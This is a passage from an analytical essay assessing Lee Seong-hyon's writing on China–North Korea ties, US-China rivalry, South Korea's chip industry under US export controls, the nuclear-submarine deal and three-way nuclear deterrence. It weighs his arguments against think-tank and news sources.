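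This argument conflicts somewhat with Lee's earlier method. In 2013 he told readers to ignore China's angry words and watch the trucks at the border, but in 2025 he wrote that "language equals policy". His answer was that a phrase missing from several high-level texts means more than a burst of anger, and he said behaviour would be the real test. But he also reported that Beijing was privately telling other governments its position was "consistent". The omissions show that China no longer wants to embarrass Kim in public, but they are weaker evidence that it has stopped wanting him to disarm.

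By spring 2026 Lee was making a stronger claim. In the Lowy Institute's *Why China now embraces a nuclear North Korea*, written after Foreign Minister Wang Yi visited Pyongyang in April, he argued that a nuclear North serves China "far better" than a disarmed one open to American influence. He reasoned that its weapons tie down US forces and prevent a unified Korea allied with Washington. As evidence, he noted that Wang had congratulated the party congress at which Kim gave up on peaceful reunification and made nuclear weapons part of the North's war plans. CSIS's *Strategic Clarity* quotes a similarly bleak view from Sydney Seiler, a former US intelligence officer for North Korea, who says that China has gone from "passively helpful" to "aggressively unhelpful".

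There is less evidence that China welcomes North Korea's nuclear weapons than that it will refuse to abandon the North. In 2018 Kim and Lee wrote that China's biggest worry about the weapons was that Japan and South Korea would want their own. That worry remains. After Xi's visit to Pyongyang in June, John Lee (2026) argued in *Why a Rogue North Korea Could Be Xi's Weakest Link* that a stronger North makes Japan, South Korea and the United States more threatening to China. The American forces that Lee Seong-hyon describes as tied down in Korea are also close to China.

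His view of that visit changed quickly. In the Lowy Institute's *Xi's visit to Pyongyang did not revive denuclearisation diplomacy*, he wrote that Beijing had acquired a "mediator's veto", meaning Kim could not escalate or strike a deal with Washington without Chinese consent. He based this on Xi's call for closer cooperation between the two countries' diplomatic, law-enforcement and military bodies, which falls far short of a veto. Lee (2026), in *The China–North Korea Summit and East Asia's Two-Theater Challenge*, was more careful. Writing at the end of July, he noted that neither side had announced new operational commitments, that China had not formally recognised the North as a nuclear state, and that Kim was unlikely to give up his autonomy. He called the relationship "symbiotic friction", a description that fits the evidence much better than the veto and is hard to reconcile with it.

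### Doubts about the axis

The "CRINK" grouping, which Lee also studies, adds Iran to China, Russia and North Korea, but Iran features little in his recent articles on North Korea. He noted in the spring that Wang's trip coincided with a US-Iran crisis, but timing alone is not evidence of coordination. The Lowy Institute's *CRINK the coalition that isn't* objects that Moscow and Tehran have no wish to be drawn into fighting in the Pacific, and that Beijing and Pyongyang prefer to benefit from the wars of the other two. Lee's analysis is better supported for the three countries he usually writes about, which CSIS's *CRINK Security Ties* considers the most likely to help one another.

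Many analysts see separate relationships even among those three. ISDP (2026), from a Stockholm policy institute, describes several overlapping relationships. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia-China-North Korea Relations* (2025), Elizabeth Wishnick recalled the Chinese historian Shen Zhihua's remark that the alliance with Pyongyang had been a "scrap of paper" since Beijing recognised Seoul. War on the Rocks' *China's Ties with North Korea Are in a Ditch* describes how relations between the two countries soured in 2024, officially their year of friendship. It quotes the historian Sergey Radchenko, who bet that Beijing had not been consulted on the defence treaty that North Korea signed with Russia that June. Lee's November paper mentions the friendship year only for the cooperation agreements it produced.

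The Russian treaty also suggests a different reason for China's recent warmth toward North Korea. Blumenthal, in *China has quietly accepted a nuclear North Korea*, agrees with Lee that Xi has stopped seriously pursuing denuclearisation, but thinks Xi is courting Kim because Kim has grown so close to Putin. Lee would say that China needs North Korea against the United States whatever Russia does. It should become easier to tell which of them is right if the war in Ukraine ends and Moscow needs fewer North Korean shells and soldiers.

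## His views on US-China rivalry, chips and South Korea's security

Lee's account of North Korea assumes that China and the United States will remain rivals for a long time, because he thinks they disagree about which of them ranks higher and neither can easily compromise on that. South Korea depends on the American military and sells many of its chips to China, so a long rivalry means repeated pressure from both.

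### A dispute over rank

In his 2019 book, Lee asked who would win the contest between the United States and China, and in his 2025 book he called it a new cold war. Between the two, he was planning a book titled *100-Year Competition*, which suggests that he expects the rivalry to outlast several presidents.

He explained the cause most directly in a Korea Times column seven months after Joe Biden took office. Biden's officials were describing relations with China as a mixture of competition, cooperation and confrontation. Lee (2021), in *US and China*, compared this description to "a concept in Zen Buddhism" and suspected that it was deliberately vague. He thought the real obstacle was Xi Jinping's demand that Washington recognise a "new era", in which China is strong and the United States treats it as an equal. He wrote that a sitting superpower could not accept that.

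Lee called the phrase "new era" a de facto mandate to change an international order centred on the United States, because it is in the Chinese Communist Party's constitution. He read a lot into the phrase, which in the constitution is part of the name of Xi's doctrine and mostly describes a stage in China's own development. Lee had better evidence in a remark by Le Yucheng, then a vice foreign minister, that the world had changed and the United States should "proactively adapt".

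Lee began by describing a China that wants to be treated as an equal, but within a few paragraphs he was describing a competition over "the leadership of the global order". These are different aims. Washington could offer China some respect without giving up much if that is mainly what China wants, but the two would have much less to discuss if China wants to take America's place. Lee also wrote that the contest had spread to values and "ways of living", but he gave no examples.

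### What talks can achieve

Lee's column predicted that Biden and Xi would fail to narrow their main differences if they met that autumn. Xi stayed away from the G20 summit in Rome, and a video call in November produced no major agreement. At later meetings, Biden and Xi restored contacts between their armed forces in November 2023, and Donald Trump and Xi suspended some of their tariffs and export restrictions for a year in October 2025. These deals don't refute Lee, who had allowed that there are "things one can compromise", but they do count against his broader claim that the more the two governments talk, the more they discover how different they are.

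By 2023 he was more worried about how the talks looked to other countries. Four senior American officials had gone to China that summer, and the CIA's director had made a secret trip in May. In *US outreach to China is raising questions and doubts in Korea*, published in the Washington newspaper The Hill, Lee and Leung (2023) argued that these visits made Washington seem desperate because the American side had initiated all of them. Lee and Zoe Leung, the research director at the Bush China Foundation, wrote that even pro-American newspapers in Seoul had started urging President Yoon Suk-yeol to repair relations with Beijing. South Koreans increasingly saw the American switch from "decoupling" to "de-risking" as a concession, and more of them wanted to hedge between the two powers.

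The article cites no poll and quotes only one South Korean headline, so it's hard to know how widespread these doubts were. Yoon himself was moving the other way. A month earlier, he had met Biden and Japan's prime minister at Camp David and agreed to closer military cooperation. Xi also travelled to California that November, which weakened the complaint that Beijing was not reciprocating.

Lee has since become harsher about Chinese diplomacy. According to the summary of his essay *Stability, Competition, and Confrontation* in Providence, an American magazine on Christianity and foreign policy, the Chinese Communist Party exploits America's desire for stability to escalate provocations without serious consequences. Lee calls this a "Christian realist" reading, after a tradition that expects self-interest to corrupt politics and therefore accepts the need for power. His 2021 column had argued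 that talks failed because the two sides wanted incompatible things. Talks that fail for that reason could still help prevent accidents, but if Beijing uses them as cover for provocations, Washington has a reason to limit them or attach conditions.

### The THAAD dispute and Seoul's quarrel with Tokyo

Park Geun-hye courted China more openly than most South Korean presidents before her, and in September 2015 she stood near Xi at a military parade in Beijing. Ten months later her government accepted THAAD, a system that Washington and Seoul said was for shooting down North Korean missiles. China objected that its radar could reach into Chinese territory. Chinese group tours to South Korea stopped, South Korean entertainers lost bookings in China, and Chinese authorities closed most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, which had given up a golf course for the THAAD site. Lee called the relationship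 an "up-and-down romance" in the title of a 2021 article for the journal China Report.

The Wilson Center's *Between Eagle and Dragon* (2022) cites a Hyundai Research Institute estimate that the retaliation cost South Korea $7.5 billion in 2017 alone, about half a percent of its GDP. Beijing punished industries it could do without, and the losses fell mostly on tourism, shops and entertainment. South Korea's total exports to China still rose that year, largely because Chinese factories kept buying South Korean memory chips.

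Lee warned in the Global Times in July 2016 that China could push Seoul towards Washington, and South Korea did later move that way. The Wilson Center found that by 2022 South Korean opinion of China had turned sharply negative and the country had its most pro-American government in years. It attributed this "at least in part" to the THAAD dispute, which seems fair, as South Koreans had also fallen out with China over air pollution, the pandemic and the ownership of cultural traditions. China's retaliation did win assurances from Seoul, which said in October 2017 that it was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join a US-led missile-defence network, and would not turn its cooperation with Washington and Tokyo into a military alliance.

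That third assurance touched on another of Lee's subjects. His 2019 article for The Washington Quarterly, "Where Is Washington?", called the United States "the missing mediator between Seoul and Tokyo" in its subtitle. South Korean courts had just ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War, and the two navies were arguing over whether a South Korean destroyer had aimed its targeting radar at a Japanese aircraft. Within months Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays.

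American mediation between South Korea and Japan has a mixed record. Barack Obama brought their leaders together in The Hague in 2014, but they reached a deal on the wartime "comfort women" only in late 2015, and it soon collapsed. The Camp David summit of 2023 accomplished more, but it built on Yoon's earlier offer to pay the forced-labour victims from a South Korean fund, a decision an American president probably couldn't have made for him.

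### Chip factories in China

Chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024, and the two biggest producers, Samsung and SK Hynix, both have large factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory, which stores data, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. By most estimates, the Xi'an factory makes more than a third of Samsung's flash memory, and the Wuxi factory makes more than a third of SK Hynix's working memory.

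In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship American equipment for making advanced chips to China. The rule was meant to hold back Chinese companies, but it also covered South Korean factories in China, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *South Korean Concerns with U.S. Semiconductor Policies*. Memory makers compete by fitting more data onto each silicon wafer, and each new generation of chips needs new tools. A factory that can't import them may keep running for years, but its chips gradually become too expensive to compete with newer ones.

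US subsidies add a second restriction. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. Recipients must agree not to expand advanced production in China by more than 5 percent for ten years. Samsung wanted a subsidy for its new factory in Texas, so its terms would limit what the company could do in Xi'an. Triolo (2024), in *South Korea*, judged that export controls and industrial policy together had put the country in one of the industry's more complex positions.

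Lee wrote about U.S. chip policy and South Korea in a 2023 article for Asia Policy, a journal published by the National Bureau of Asian Research. The University of South Florida lists the article as "U.S. Semiconductor Policy and South Korea: A Delicate Balancing Act". Seoul was trying to protect its own industry, and a new law, the K-CHIPS Act, offered a 15 percent tax break (National Bureau of Asian Research, 2023). Washington also wanted Seoul to do more than comply with U.S. rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2023 that the White House wanted Seoul to stop Samsung and SK Hynix from filling the gap if China banned chips from their American competitor Micron. China restricted Micron's sales the following month.

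Lee and Leung wrote in their article that Washington had used the controls "effectively" to slow China's rise as a technological and military power. The article appeared two weeks after the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, which many people in Washington had thought the controls would prevent. Restrictions can raise China's costs without stopping it, and the article did not separate these effects. Lee and Leung urged Washington to coordinate more closely with its allies so that Beijing could not exploit divisions among them. The Council on Foreign Relations makes a more specific version of the same request, urging American officials to acknowledge directly what allies risk by reducing their economic ties with China.

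The rules have since become less predictable for the South Korean companies. Washington first gave them a one-year exemption, then made it open-ended in October 2023. In August 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing the exemption and intended to grant licenses to keep existing plants running, but not to expand or upgrade them. Since January 2026 the companies have relied on annual approvals. They can plan production for the coming year, but a new generation of tools takes longer than that to pay for itself.

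Since December 2024, US controls have restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside AI processors, including chips made in South Korea. No public statement by Lee on artificial intelligence itself could be readily found. *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), by AMRO, a Singapore office that monitors East Asian economies, adds possible US tariffs to the industry's risks. It also attributes South Korea's difficulty in moving beyond memory to domestic weaknesses that better treatment from Washington would not fix, including a shortage of chip designers.

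### The submarine deal as a guarantee

In November 2025 Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae-myung announced that the United States would support South Korea in building nuclear-powered submarines. South Koreans had long worried that a future American president might abandon them. In *The logic behind South Korea's nuclear submarine deal*, published by the Lowy Institute, Lee Seong-hyon argued that the deal made abandonment much less likely.

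His reasoning rested on industrial ties. South Korea had promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, and South Korea's Hanwha had bought a shipyard in Philadelphia. Seoul needs changes to a nuclear cooperation agreement to get submarine fuel, and Congress could try to block them, but Lee asked how a member from Pennsylvania could vote against so many jobs. He thought that by the time another president took office, the two countries' shipbuilding and chip supply chains would be too entangled to separate. He concluded that "mutual, irreversible interdependence" was the ultimate security guarantee.

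Lee combined several bargains that could be separated. The $350 billion was part of a trade deal in which Washington lowered its tariffs, so a vote against submarine fuel would not automatically cancel it. South Korean officials have also said they want to build the submarines at home, although Trump said they would be built in Philadelphia. If they are built in South Korea, a member of Congress could support the Philadelphia shipyard and still oppose the fuel. The existing nuclear agreement also forbids military use of material supplied under it, so amending it as Lee proposed may not be enough.

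Lee may have overstated the difficulty of getting the deal past Congress. A president who supported the deal could veto a resolution against it, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses. Delay looks like a bigger danger. South Korea published its plan in May 2026, and The Washington Times (2026) quoted the defence minister as aiming to launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s and put it into service in the second half of that decade or later. The project therefore has to survive at least two American presidential elections before the first launch.

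Lee had written that the submarine deal was "already underway". According to the Arms Control Association's *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, the two governments met in early June 2026 to discuss the nuclear provisions, and Seoul promised to use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs. But the Korea Economic Institute's *Pathways to Cooperation for South Korea’s Successful Nuclear-Powered Submarine* says the issue is not close to resolution, and lists legal restrictions, export controls and industrial bottlenecks among the obstacles.

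It's also doubtful that investment provides this much protection. In September 2025, after South Korean companies had spent billions of dollars on factories in the United States, immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. The investment didn't prevent the raid, though Washington let the detainees go home within days, which suggests that it did care about the investment.

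### Three nuclear powers

The submarines will carry conventional weapons, so South Korea will still rely on extended deterrence, the American promise to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. In *The Three-Body Trap*, Lee (2026) argued that China is making deterrence harder to manage. The title refers to a problem in physics: the orbits of two bodies can be calculated exactly, but no general formula predicts the long-term motion of three. Lee compared this to nuclear deterrence. Washington and Moscow had kept a stable balance for eight decades, he wrote, because each could destroy the other, and they had developed treaties, hotlines and signals to manage it. Now the United States faces two major nuclear opponents that cooperate politically but operate separately.

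One difficulty is agreeing on numbers. If the United States wanted as many warheads as China and Russia combined, and Russia insisted on having as many as the United States, both could be satisfied only if China had none. Each side would have a reason to keep building, and the last treaty limiting long-range American and Russian weapons expired six weeks before Lee's brief came out.

This matters less if a country only needs enough weapons to survive an attack and hit back. Lee himself says China is expanding its arsenal to get a credible "second-strike capability", which he credits with keeping the Cold War stable. On that reasoning, China might be less inclined to use its weapons early in a crisis if it no longer feared losing them in a first strike. Lee also makes the past look more orderly than it was. Washington and Moscow came close to war over Cuba in 1962, and China already had nuclear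 weapons when it fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969.

NSI's *Tri-polar Deterrence* explains more precisely when a third power complicates deterrence. If the two opponents have separate disputes with the United States, whatever deters the one that is harder to deter should also deter the other, and both disputes are unlikely to break out at the same time. If the opponents act together, existing theory can treat them as a single opponent, as it did in the Cold War. The difficult case is when the second opponent acts only because the first already has. Lee's description of China and Russia as aligned but separate allows for that case but doesn't show how likely it is.

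The danger for South Korea would be a war over Taiwan that drew in American forces and gave North Korea or Russia an opportunity. ISDP's *Redesigning Extended Deterrence in the Third Nuclear Age* reaches a similar conclusion about the strain on America's promises to its allies. Such a war would also test Lee's faith in industrial ties, because American shipyards would need South Korean help just when Seoul most wanted to keep its forces and weapons at home.

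### Alignment, or cooperation with both

Some analysts think Seoul should side openly with Washington. ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, argues in *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) that South Korea should match its export controls to American standards and treat its reliance on Chinese raw materials as a national security weakness, though it acknowledges that a complete break with China is unrealistic. Supporters of this view can point to South Korea's existing economic ties with the United States. CNAS (2026), another Washington institute, reports that South Korea was the top source of American jobs from reshoring and foreign investment between 2023 and early 2025.

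Others want to keep working with both powers. Moon and Yeon, in *Clashes of techno-statecraft*, blame the technology conflict on state intervention by both China and the United States, and treat South Korea as a middle power trying to limit the damage. Chung-in Moon, who advised President Moon Jae-in, has long argued that Seoul should avoid choosing a side and promote cooperation among many countries.

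Lee is closer to the first group. He wants the alliance to become harder to break, and he thinks American inconsistency encourages hedging, which he does not consider a good strategy in itself. ITIF mostly tells Seoul what to change, but Lee also asks Washington to coordinate with its allies and stop surprising them. He is more confident than Moon that South Korea can bargain from inside the alliance, because he thinks the United States now needs South Korean shipyards and factories.

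Events since 2016 offer some support to both sides. China's retaliation over THAAD showed that good relations with Beijing can collapse over a decision about South Korea's own defence, and the US withdrawal of the chip exemption in 2025 showed that Washington's policies can also hurt an ally's factories. President Lee Jae-myung has so far avoided fully choosing between the two powers. Within four days in the autumn of 2025, he hosted Trump and then Xi in Gyeongju, and secured American backing for the submarines without provoking anything like the Chinese boycott of 2017.
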